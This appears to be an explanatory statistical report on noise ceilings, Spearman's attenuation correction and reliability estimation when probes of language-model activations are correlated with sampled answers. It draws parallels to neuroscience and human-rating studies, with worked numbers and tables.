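# Sampling noise ceilings and attenuation when model activations are correlated with sampled outputs

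## How one sampled answer limits a correlation

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), randomly samples one according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Each sampled answer, or complete run through a longer task, is called a *rollout*.

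Many researchers want to know whether a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads or writes text, correlate with its behavior. They usually use a *probe*, a simple and mostly linear predictor trained to estimate some quantity from activations, such as the chance that an answer is right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models (which refine a whole stretch of text over several passes), builds a very simple probe by subtracting the average activation over failed attempts from the average over attempts that passed. The difference gives a direction, and an attempt's probe score is the projection of its activation onto that direction.

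A researcher might test a probe by running it on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, scoring the model's answer to each, and reporting the correlation between probe output and score. If the answers vary between rollouts and each prompt has only one scored answer, even a perfect probe cannot be expected to reach a correlation of 1. The maximum expected correlation depends on the model and the choice of prompts. Psychologists encountered the same problem with mental tests and had worked out most of the algebra by 1910. Worked numbers below that have no source beside them were calculated from the definitions for this report.

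### One prompt, one score

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly on 70% of rollouts, so the prompt's *propensity* is 0.70. Propensity is the average score the model would get on the prompt over infinitely many rollouts, which for a yes/no behaviour is the probability of the behaviour. A single rollout scores either 1 or 0, so its score differs from the propensity by +0.30 with probability 0.7 and by −0.70 with probability 0.3. This error averages zero (0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0), but its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and its standard deviation is 0.46, almost half the length of the 0-to-1 scale.

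This error is *sampling noise*. A textbook chapter, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, illustrates it with students who toss a coin before reporting their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Each report is off by a year, but the average of ten reports from one student is quite close to the true age.

Across a set of prompts the propensities differ, and a probe has to pick up those differences. The law of total variance separates them from the noise. With y for the score from one rollout and p for the propensity of the prompt,

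$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,].$$

Var(p) is the variance of propensity across prompts. The other term is the noise variance of a single 0/1 score, p(1−p), averaged over the prompts. *Reliability* is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences in propensity between prompts, Var(p)/Var(y).

### Why a probe cannot foresee the draw

Activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, are a fixed function of the prompt, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Random sampling happens afterwards and doesn't affect them. The probe therefore has one output per prompt, f, whichever answer follows.

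Within any one prompt, then, f is constant while the error y − p averages zero. Their covariance is zero within every prompt and so across the whole set, which means that Cov(f, y) = Cov(f, p). Noise leaves the covariance alone. What it does enlarge is the standard deviation of y, and a correlation divides by that standard deviation:

$$r(f,y) = r(f,p)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}.$$

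This shrinking of the correlation towards zero is called *attenuation*. A probe that tracked propensity perfectly would have r(f, p) = 1, and its correlation with the scores would equal the *noise ceiling*, which is the square root of the reliability.

The same reasoning gives a limit for R², the share of variance that a predictor accounts for. The average squared error of the probe splits into two parts,

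$$\mathrm{E}[(y-f)^2] = \mathrm{E}[(p-f)^2] + \mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,],$$

and a better probe can only reduce the part that contains f. The best attainable R² is therefore 1 − E[p(1−p)]/Var(y), which equals Var(p)/Var(y), the reliability itself.

Both limits describe the correlation to expect on prompts outside the training set. A linear probe often has more coefficients than there are training prompts, so it can fit the random draws in its training scores and correlate almost perfectly with them. On held-out prompts, the observed correlation can still exceed the ceiling by chance. With 100 prompts and propensities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ceiling is 0.58 and the standard error of a perfect probe's correlation is about 0.07, so an observed correlation of 0.65 would not contradict the ceiling.

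The argument depends on when the researcher reads the activations. Once the model has begun to answer, its activations contain information about the tokens already sampled, so some of the randomness has been resolved. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* pools activations over the tokens of the response, so its probe can separate a passing from a failing attempt at the same problem. The study measures this with a within-problem AUC, which is how often a passing attempt gets a higher probe score than a failing attempt at the same problem. A probe that used only activations from before the answer would give every attempt at a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUC would be 0.5, which is chance.

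### The ceiling for R² and the ceiling for r

The ceilings for R² and for the correlation are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to large errors. With evenly spread propensities, the reliability of a single rollout is 1/3, so the ceiling is 0.33 for R² and 0.58 for the correlation. A probe that correlates 0.50 with single-rollout scores reaches 87% of the correlation ceiling (0.50/0.577), or equivalently 75% of the R² ceiling (0.25/0.333). Someone who compares its correlation of 0.50 with the reliability of 0.33 will conclude that the probe exceeds the ceiling and may start looking for a data leak. The opposite mistake, comparing its R² of 0.25 with the correlation ceiling of 0.58, leads to the conclusion that the probe misses more than half of the predictable variation.

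Test theorists call the square root of reliability the "index of reliability", which is the correlation between a score and the true value behind it. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective* traces the formula to Abelson, who derived it in 1911, and to Truman Kelley, who found it independently in 1916. The name comes from Kelley's phrase "an even more significant index of reliability", which a later author capitalized. *Procedures in employment psychology* applies the idea to personnel selection. Foremen's ratings of workers usually have low reliability, so investigators should not expect a selection test to correlate highly with them. The book recommends judging the correlation against the square root of the product of the test's and the ratings' reliabilities instead of against 1.00.

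The square-root rule does not give the limits for other measures of success. In the evenly spread case, a perfect probe of propensity would reach an AUC of 0.83 across prompts and would correctly predict whether each answer was right or wrong 75% of the time.

### How the spread of propensities sets the ceiling

Averaging K rollouts per prompt divides the noise variance by K and leaves Var(p) as it was. It helps to express the noise as a ratio. Let s, the *noise ratio*, be the noise variance of one rollout divided by the variance of propensity across prompts. The reliability of a K-rollout mean is then

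$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]/K} = \frac{K}{K+s}.$$

For propensities uniform on 0 to 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and the average of p(1−p) is 1/6, which gives s = 2. One rollout has reliability 1/3 and a correlation ceiling of 0.58. The ceiling rises to 0.85 with 5 rollouts, 0.91 with 10 and 0.98 with 50.

Real prompt sets are seldom uniform. The Beta distribution is a convenient family of shapes on the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters a and b and mean m = a/(a+b); the uniform case is Beta(1,1). Its variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1), and the average noise variance is m(1−m)(a+b)/(a+b+1). The ratio of the noise variance to the Beta variance is therefore s = a+b, and the reliability of a K-rollout mean is K/(K+a+b).

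| Spread of propensities | Mean | s | Ceiling, 1 rollout | 5 rollouts | 10 rollouts | 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Beta(1, 1): uniform | 0.50 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Beta(0.1, 4.9): rare behaviour | 0.02 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Beta(5, 5): bunched around 0.5 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

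Under Beta(0.5, 0.5), the model nearly always succeeds on some prompts and nearly always fails on others, so one answer per prompt gives a good deal of information about these propensities. Under Beta(5, 5), most propensities lie between about 0.35 and 0.65. Because they vary little and each score is close to a coin toss, even a perfect probe would correlate only 0.30 with one rollout per prompt. A reader who saw 0.30 without the ceiling would probably think the probe was weak.

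The rare behaviour matters because much safety research concerns things a model rarely does. With Beta(0.1, 4.9), the model shows the behaviour on 2% of rollouts. About 60% of prompts have a propensity below 0.1%, and roughly 6% have one above 10%. The ceiling for one rollout is 0.41, the same as for Beta(2.5, 2.5), where the behaviour occurs half the time. Rarity alone does not lower the ceiling, but it makes estimation harder. Of 1,000 prompts with one rollout each, only about 20 will show the behaviour, so the observed correlation depends on those 20.

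The choice of prompts matters as much as the model. Suppose a researcher starts with prompts whose propensities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, then keeps only those between 0.25 and 0.75, perhaps to avoid prompts that are far too easy or far too hard. The noise ratio rises from 2 to 11, and the single-rollout ceiling falls from 0.58 to 0.29, even though the model and the probe are the same. Correlations from different prompt sets are therefore comparable only when each is reported with its own ceiling.

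Test theorists have examined whether the Beta family describes real data. Lord (1964), in *True-Score Theory*, combined binomial errors with a four-parameter Beta distribution of true scores and found that the model fitted most distributions of test scores. Wilcox, in *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, showed on real data that the Beta-binomial model can fit badly enough to seriously affect the reliability estimate, and can give inadmissible parameter values. The rule K/(K+s) holds without the Beta assumption, which is needed only for the shortcut s = a+b. It seems sensible to use the Beta shapes to plan a study and to compute s from the repeated rollouts when reporting it.

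### Spearman's correction

If noise shrinks a correlation by a known factor, dividing by that factor should restore it. Charles Spearman, a psychologist who was then beginning to study intelligence, proposed this in 1904 in "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things". For two noisy measurements x and y,

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}},$$

where r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. (Spearman's rank correlation is a different statistic.)

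The correction is simpler for a probe that reads activations before the answer. The probe's output does not vary between rollouts, so its reliability with respect to sampling noise is 1, and the correction divides the observed correlation by the noise ceiling of the scores. If propensities are spread uniformly across prompts and each prompt has one rollout, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.45/0.577 = 0.78, which estimates how well the probe tracks propensity. The gap between 0.78 and 1 comes from the probe's own error, due to a poor fit, too little training data or information that the activations do not hold in linear form.

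Collecting more prompts is no substitute for the correction. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an old textbook, proves that errors unrelated to anything else leave the sum of products of the two variables unchanged but inflate both standard deviations. This shrinks the correlation, and the book notes that more observations alone do not help. A study with 10,000 prompts and one rollout each gets a very precise estimate of the attenuated correlation.

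As Traub recounts, Spearman used the formula to challenge Karl Pearson's finding that siblings resemble each other equally in physical and mental traits, with a correlation of about 0.5 for both. After correction, Spearman put the correlation for mental traits at 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong" because it could give correlations above 1, and he demanded proofs. Spearman supplied one in 1907. In 1910 he answered that sampling error could produce values above 1, and that the investigator should then set the coefficient to 1. Following that advice hides cases in which an assumption has failed. Corrected correlations above 1 also occur with difficulty scores for images.

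Spearman and William Brown published proofs in 1910, and both credited the statistician Udny Yule. The proofs explicitly assume that errors average zero, that they are uncorrelated with the true values, and that the errors of one measurement are independent of the errors of any other.

For rollouts, the error averages zero by definition, since propensity is the long-run average. But this means that if a faulty answer key always marks a correct answer wrong, the mistake becomes part of the propensity, and neither resampling nor correcting for attenuation will reveal it.

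The condition about true values requires only zero covariance between error and true value, which follows whenever the error averages zero at every propensity. This is true even though the size of the noise depends on the propensity. Its variance, p(1−p), is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and almost zero near 0 or 1.

Real studies can go wrong when measurement errors are not independent. Suppose a researcher correlates an answer's correctness with its length and takes both from the same rollout. A rollout that strays from the problem may be both long and wrong, so the two errors are correlated. The observed correlation then combines the correlation across prompts with the correlation within them, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates the combined value. Brown raised an objection of this kind in 1910, arguing that errors of measurement are not really accidental. Spearman replied that an investigator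 who finds linked errors should design a better experiment. This is easy with rollouts, because the researcher can take length from one half of them and correctness from the other.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Spearman's correction needs reliabilities, and in 1904 Spearman simply assumed that the investigator had two independent measurements of each characteristic. The step that made the method practical came in 1910, when Spearman and Brown published adjacent articles in the *British Journal of Psychology* with a formula for the reliability of a longer test. If a single measurement has reliability r₁, the average of n comparable measurements has reliability

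$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1+(n-1)\,r_1}.$$

"Comparable" here means parallel in the strict sense. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* defines parallel tests as tests with the same true score for every person, the same error variance and uncorrelated errors, and it notes that nobody can check these conditions with only two tests. Independent rollouts of one prompt at fixed settings meet them because they are draws from the same distribution. The K/(K+s) rule is the Spearman–Brown formula with r₁ = 1/(1+s) and n = K. Solving it for K gives the number of rollouts needed to reach a target reliability.

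### Estimating reliability from repeated rollouts

This is useful only with an estimate of the reliability, which a single rollout per prompt cannot give. The resulting zeros and ones look the same whether every prompt has a propensity of 0.5 or half the prompts always succeed and the other half always fail. Estimating the reliability takes two or more rollouts for at least some prompts, and there are three common ways to use them.

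The *split-half* method randomly divides each prompt's K rollouts into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two averages across prompts. This correlation, r, estimates the reliability of K/2 rollouts. The Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 converts it to the reliability of all K rollouts, 2r/(1+r). The result depends on the split. Ten rollouts can be halved in 126 ways, and Traub reports that Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson complained in 1937 about how much the results could vary between splits. Averaging over many splits removes most of this problem.

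The *intraclass correlation (ICC)* compares the variance between prompts with the variance between repeats of the same prompt. Let MSB be the between-prompt mean square from a one-way analysis of variance and MSW the within-prompt mean square. The reliability of the K-rollout mean is 1 − MSW/MSB, and that of one rollout is (MSB − MSW)/(MSB + (K−1)MSW). The R function *iccbin*, for 0/1 data, offers this estimate and two others. Both of the others fit a logistic model in which each prompt has its own random shift in log-odds, then compute the correlation between two 0/1 outcomes from the same prompt, by linear approximation or simulation. Some software instead reports an ICC on the log-odds scale. That ICC describes a hypothetical continuous variable behind the answers and does not give the noise ceiling.

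For a prompt with observed success rate p̂ over K sampled answers, p̂(1−p̂)/(K−1) is an unbiased estimate of the binomial noise variance in that rate. Subtracting the average of these estimates across prompts from the variance of the observed rates gives an estimate of Var(p), the variance of the true success rates. Dividing that estimate by the variance of the observed rates gives the reliability.

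In a constructed example, the methods all give a reliability of about 0.67. Suppose 500 prompts have four rollouts each, and exactly 100 prompts have zero correct answers, 100 have one, and so on up to four. Uniform propensities produce this pattern on average. The observed rates have a variance of 0.125. The average of p̂(1−p̂) is also 0.125, and dividing it by 3 gives a noise variance of 0.0417. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0833, or 1/12, so the reliability is 0.0833/0.125 = 0.67. The analysis of variance also gives 0.67. Two random halves of two rollouts correlate at about 0.50, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.67 for all four rollouts. The formula K/(K+s), with K = 4 and s = 2, gives 4/6, or 0.67.

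Dividing by K instead of K−1 in the binomial step is an easy mistake to make. Here it would make the noise variance 0.031 and the reliability 0.75, which overstates the ceiling as 0.87 instead of 0.82. The error is serious with few rollouts. With only one, every p̂ is 0 or 1, so the estimated noise is zero and the reliability appears perfect.

For 0/1 scores with the same number of rollouts on every prompt, the ICC and the binomial subtraction are the same estimator, except for whether the variance between prompts is divided by N or N−1, where N is the number of prompts. Both also match Kuder and Richardson's formula 21 (KR-21), published in 1937. In educational testing, KR-21 is considered a rough shortcut because it assumes that all items on a test are equally difficult and underestimates reliability when they are not, as *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* explains.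 Here the items are rollouts, and the assumption holds by design because nothing distinguishes one rollout of a prompt from another.

The three methods can stop agreeing when the data are less tidy. If the score is a rating from 1 to 10, p̂(1−p̂) no longer describes the noise, and the researcher should use the ICC or split halves instead. If the number of rollouts is unequal, the researcher has to choose weights, and different weights give somewhat different answers. With few prompts, or propensities that hardly differ, any of the three estimates can be negative, which means that the reliability can't be distinguished from zero. All three are wrong if the rollouts are not independent. For example, software that reuses a random seed or returns a cached answer makes the repeats agree too closely, which inflates the estimated reliability.

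Language models suit this theory better than people do in one respect, because a model can take the same test repeatedly without remembering it. Kuder and Richardson noted that psychologists rarely gave the same test twice, because people remember the material and change between sittings. Kelley also objected to repeated tests because memory carries errors over from one to the next. In 1945, as Traub describes, Louis Guttman defined error purely as variation over repeated trials with the same person and the same items. On that definition, the correlation between two independent trials estimates the reliability, while a single trial gives at best a lower bound. Independent trials were mostly an ideal with people, but a researcher can run as many as the budget allows on a model that starts each rollout from a fresh context.

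### What noise does to a slope

Some studies report a regression slope alongside or instead of the correlation. Noise affects the two differently, depending on which variable is noisy.

If the researcher regresses the score y on the probe output f, the slope is Cov(f, y)/Var(f). Noise in the score changes neither the expected covariance nor Var(f), so the expected slope is the same as when regressing propensity on f. A probe whose output equals the propensity exactly has an expected slope of 1, whether each prompt has one rollout or fifty. The number of rollouts affects only the scatter around the line, and therefore the slope's standard error and the correlation. For this probe, the correlation is 0.58 with one rollout per prompt and uniform propensities.

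The regression can also be reversed, with the noisy score as the predictor, to ask how much an internal quantity rises as measured behaviour rises. The slope is then Cov(f, y)/Var(y), and the noise inflates the denominator. The expected slope equals the true slope times the reliability, an effect statisticians call *regression dilution*. In the uniform case, prompts that scored 1 have an average propensity of 2/3, and prompts that scored 0 have an average of 1/3. A perfect probe therefore rises by an average of only 1/3 when the score rises by 1, although it rises by 1 when the propensity does. The correlation is 0.58 in both directions because correlation is symmetric.

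Dividing a diluted slope by the reliability, without taking the square root, therefore corrects it. A researcher needs this correction to describe how activations relate to propensity, but should leave the slope uncorrected when guessing a prompt's propensity from a single observed score. The best linear guess after one success is 0.67, which already allows for the luck in that one answer.

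## Brain recordings and human ratings

A neuron in an animal's auditory cortex seldom responds in exactly the same way when the animal hears the same sound twice. Even a perfect model that predicts the response from the stimulus can therefore account only for the part that repeats. The same limit applies when a probe is tested on single answers. Each presentation of the stimulus corresponds to a rollout, and the neuron's average response over infinitely many presentations corresponds to the propensity. Neuroscientists have calculated ceilings from several kinds of repeat, including responses from other people's brains, and the meaning of the ceiling depends on the kind of repeat.

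### Signal power in single neurons

A correlation of 0.5 between a model and a neuron's recorded response could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a poor model of a reliable one. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, describe two early attempts to separate these cases. In 2002 Sahani and Linden divided the variance of the response into signal power, SP, which depends on the stimulus, and noise power, NP, which does not. The response to a single presentation has an average variance of TP = SP + NP. Averaging N presentations leaves Var(ȳ) = SP + NP/N. Solving the two equations gives

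$$SP = \frac{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) - TP}{N-1}.$$

In 2004 Hsu and colleagues divided a model's correlation by the highest value it could reach,

$$CC_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{SP}{SP + NP/N}}.$$

The noise ceiling for N rollouts is √(N/(N+s)), where s = NP/SP is the ratio of noise power to signal power. Hsu and colleagues estimated this ceiling from split halves, and Schoppe and colleagues showed that it can also be calculated directly from the signal power.

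Suppose an experimenter plays a sound 20 times. The single responses have an average variance of 10, and the averaged response has a variance of 1.45. The signal power is (20 × 1.45 − 10)/19 = 1, so the noise power is 9. The ceiling on a model's correlation is 0.83 with the averaged response and 0.32 with a single response. A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the averaged response reaches 60% of its ceiling and accounts for 36% of the explainable variance.

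Sahani and Linden's score, signal power explained, divides the reduction in variance that a model achieves by the signal power. It penalizes predictions that vary too much and has no lower limit. Schoppe and colleagues found an average score of 15% across 77 ferret neurons; setting negative values to zero would have raised it above 19%. They prefer the normalized correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

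None of these formulas works with one presentation, for the same reason that reliability can't be estimated from one rollout per prompt. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* sets the normalized correlation equal to the raw one in such cases. This assumes a ceiling of 1, so it can only understate the model's performance.

### Lower and upper ceilings

Representational similarity analysis compares a brain with a model without pairing individual neurons with activations. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher calculates how much the brain's two response patterns differ and records the results in a dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then builds the same kind of matrix from the model's activations and correlates the two. Because participants' matrices differ, no single model matrix can match all of them perfectly. In a 2014 paper introducing a software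 toolbox for the method, Nili and colleagues set out a lower and an upper ceiling for the model's correlation with the participants' matrices.

*Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* gives the usual calculation of the noise ceiling. The upper ceiling is the mean correlation between each participant's matrix and the group average. It is slightly too high because the group average includes the participant's own noise. The lower ceiling is calculated the same way, but with that participant left out of the average. It is too low because an average over a limited number of other people is itself noisy. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the data cannot reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling, so finding its remaining faults would take more data.

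The width of the gap follows from the Spearman–Brown formula if all participants share one signal and have independent noise of equal size. Let r₁ be the reliability of one participant's matrix and R_n the reliability of an average over n participants. For ordinary correlations, the following expressions, derived for this report, hold in large samples:

$$\text{lower} = \sqrt{r_1 R_{n-1}}, \qquad \text{true} = \sqrt{r_1}, \qquad \text{upper} = \sqrt{r_1 / R_n}.$$

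With r₁ = 0.2 and ten participants, the true ceiling of 0.45 lies between 0.37 and 0.53. Twenty participants narrow the range to 0.41–0.49.

The same pair of ceilings can be computed from one participant's data. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain is captured* (2025) used 80 EEG responses (electrical recordings from the scalp) to each test image and scored its models against the average of 40. Its lower ceiling is the correlation between that average and the average of the other 40, and its upper ceiling is the correlation between that average and the average of all 80. Both halves are equally noisy, so the lower ceiling estimates the reliability of a 40-response average, which is the square of the true ceiling. If the lower ceiling were 0.50, the true ceiling would be 0.71 and the upper ceiling 0.87. A model that scored 0.60 would then exceed the lower ceiling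 but still be 0.11 below the true one.

### Repeated trials and other participants

Stable differences between people count as signal when the noise ceiling is estimated from one person's repeated trials, and as noise when it is estimated by comparing different people. Suppose that 20% of the variance in a brain region's response is shared by everyone, 20% is repeatable but specific to one person, and 60% changes from one presentation to the next. Repeated trials then give a single-presentation ceiling of √0.40 = 0.63, while comparison with the average of very many other people gives √0.20 = 0.45. A model fitted separately to each participant can learn the person-specific part, so it could correlate at 0.55 with the recordings, which is 87% of the first ceiling and 122% of the second.

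In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived how the common estimators behave when the underlying signal is identical in every repeat and when it differs. They checked the results on simulated recordings, EEG, and fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of brain called voxels. If the signal is identical, subtracting the noise variance recovers the ceiling for the averaged response, apart from errors that shrink as the recording gets longer. If it differs, subtraction and split halves both underestimate that ceiling, although the error shrinks as repeats are added.

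When the ceiling is estimated by correlating one participant with the others, the lower and upper estimates both converge to values below the true ceiling for a single recording as participants are added. In simulations by Maier and colleagues, the upper estimate fell below the true ceiling from about eight participants. Another method, which predicts one participant's activity from that of the others and extrapolates to an infinite number of people, also tends to underestimate the ceiling. Maier and colleagues suggest this may explain why published model scores often exceed ceilings calculated this way. Representational similarity analysis avoids the bias because the model makes the same prediction for every participant and so cannot fit individual differences.

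When trials are repeated, a first viewing of a film may evoke a different response from the second, and electrode positions can change between sessions. Slow drifts that affect several trials alike look like signal and inflate every estimate. But a change in heart rate that the same scene always triggers counts as signal, because a model of the stimulus could in principle predict it.

A ceiling estimated from repeated trials is better for predicting one person's recordings. When the goal is to find what human brains have in common, it makes sense to treat differences between people as noise and accept a lower ceiling.

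Behavioral studies can seldom give one person the same test twice, so they often have to use other participants. For *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people for each of 12 visual memory tasks and split them into two groups of ten. They treated each group's average as a noisy estimate of the probability of a correct response on each trial. Even their best models remained well below the consistency between the two human groups.

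### A ceiling with noise on both sides

The predictor can be noisy too. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity*, trained networks to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people, using 1,367 images from a public dataset with ratings from 25 participants. Twenty times, they split the participants into groups of 12 and 13, and the two groups' mean ratings correlated 0.50 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to a reliability of 0.67 for all 25 participants, which gives a ceiling of 0.82.

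For the predictions, the researchers trained a small prediction layer ten times on top of each of six pretrained image networks, which they left unchanged. The ten variants of each network form 45 pairs. The average correlation between the two sets of predictions in a pair is the reliability of one variant, and it ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. This value needs no Spearman–Brown correction because the researchers scored the variants one at a time. A *replicate* is one instance of whatever randomness a researcher averages over, which here means a participant for the human data and a training run for the models.

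The joint ceiling is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{\text{human}} \times r_{\text{model}}},$$

which is Spearman's correction rearranged with a true correlation of 1. The reliabilities themselves go under the root. For a model reliability of 0.91 this gives √(0.67 × 0.91) = 0.78, and multiplying the two separate ceilings, 0.82 × 0.95, gives the same result. Taking the square roots first and then putting them under another root would give 0.88, which is too high. Multiplying the reliabilities without any root would give 0.61, which is less than the best network actually achieved.

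| Network | Correlation with ratings | Model reliability | Joint ceiling | Share of joint ceiling | Correlation after removing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 81% | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 79% | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 76% | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 73% | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 65% | 0.15 |
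| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.20 |

The shares were calculated for this report. The last column gives the correlation that remains after Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for participants' separate ratings of image quality. The two VGG networks reach about three quarters of their ceiling, but almost none of their correlation with the ratings is specific to authenticity. A ceiling measures how repeatable the ratings are, regardless of what makes them repeatable.

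The joint ceiling applies to a single training run, while the human ceiling of 0.82 applies to any predictor. Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants raised the correlation to 0.73, or 89% of the human ceiling. Removing the training noise from DenseNet161 alone should raise its correlation only from 0.63 to 0.63/√0.90 = 0.66. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from combining different networks, although the ensemble was tested on a different set of images.

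In the same data, mean authenticity and mean quality correlate 0.84, and their reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.76. Applying Spearman's correction for this report gives 0.84/√(0.67 × 0.76) = 1.18, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1. The likely cause is that the same people gave both ratings, which links the errors. A participant who disliked an image for personal reasons could lower both scores. Splitting the participants between the two ratings would remove that link.

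### How reporting choices change the score

Researchers often discard recording sites with low ceilings, partly because dividing by a small, uncertain number is unstable. The cutoffs vary widely. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) predicted fMRI responses from language models' ratings of word meanings and kept voxels with a ceiling above 0.4. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) kept voxels with a ceiling above 0.05. They estimated the ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from another's, which can exclude voxels that respond reliably but differently in each person.

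The cutoff can change the result considerably. Suppose half the voxels in a region have a ceiling of 0.6 and a model correlation of 0.36, and the other half have a ceiling of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.06. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps them all, for an average correlation of 0.21 and an average of 45% of the ceiling. A cutoff of 0.4 raises these figures to 0.36 and 60% with the same model and recordings. Using the same data to select voxels and to normalize their scores creates a bias in the other direction. Voxels whose ceilings were overestimated by chance are more likely to pass the cutoff, and dividing by those ceilings lowers the model's normalized score.

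Using a ceiling from another dataset can cause a similar error. If one presentation has a reliability of 0.10, the ceiling is 0.32. A second experiment that averages three such presentations has a reliability of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.50. A model correlation of 0.21 is 66% of the first ceiling but only 42% of the second. Selecting reliable voxels also raises the ceiling, so a ceiling calculated before selection no longer applies.

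In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) kept the 10% most reliable voxels and divided every correlation by a fixed ceiling of 0.32. Parra reports validating this ceiling with a leave-one-out estimate, but one constant cannot reflect differences between participants or voxels. The highest normalized score, 0.65, corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21.

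A score expressed as a fraction of the ceiling can also look more impressive than the raw correlation. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) reports scores of about 60% of the ceiling in the primary auditory cortex, estimating the ceiling from correlations between participants. That would be a correlation of 0.48 if the ceiling were 0.8, but only 0.06 if it were 0.1. Estimates of a low ceiling also have larger relative error. If the plausible range for the ceiling is 0.06 to 0.14, a correlation of 0.06 could be anywhere from 43% to 100% of it.

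*TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model of fMRI responses to films, describes a normalized correlation of 0.54 as 54% of explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, about 29%. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, compares patterns of scores across recording sites and divides their similarity by the brain pattern's reliability rather than by its square root. For a correlation, this is correct only if the model's pattern is as unreliable as the brain's. At the lowest reliability Jia accepts, 0.10, dividing by the reliability multiplies the similarity by 10, whereas dividing by the square root would multiply it by 3.2.

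Reporting the raw correlation beside the ceiling lets readers check or undo these choices. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* shows the ceiling on its graphs and leaves the correlations uncorrected. Kolling and colleagues report the raw correlation, the ceiling and their ratio for ratings from 921 participants. For words without context, the correlation is 0.73 and the ceiling is 0.92. For words in sentences designed to weaken the property being rated, the correlation is 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.86. The ratios are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.81, so the lower raw correlation may be due more to less reliable ratings than to worse predictions.

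When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. It runs from the raw correlation, which assumes a ceiling of 1, to the correlation divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. If 0.32 were such a bound for Parra's voxels, the interval for the best score would be 0.21 to 0.65.

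## Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly

A service that chooses between a cheap and an expensive model for each question could save money by predicting which questions the cheap one will get right. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model will answer correctly from the activations it computes while processing the question. These activations are computed before any of the answer is sampled, so the noise ceiling applies to them directly.

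The label for each question was the model's share of correct answers over several rollouts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, answered each question only 5 times because its rollouts take a lot of compute. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, answered each question 50 times. The questions were about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, and each has a second label for human difficulty, calculated from students' results.

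For each label, the researchers fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to predict the label from the activations at one layer and one token position. They trained the probe and chose its settings on 800 problems, then tested it once on the other 2,975. They measured its performance with Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation between the ranks of two variables.

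| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from question words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, from activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, from question words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success, from question length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

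Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human difficulty is easier to decode with a linear probe than the model's success, and that success becomes harder to decode as reasoning effort rises. Both conclusions depend on comparing correlations across labels that may differ in reliability.

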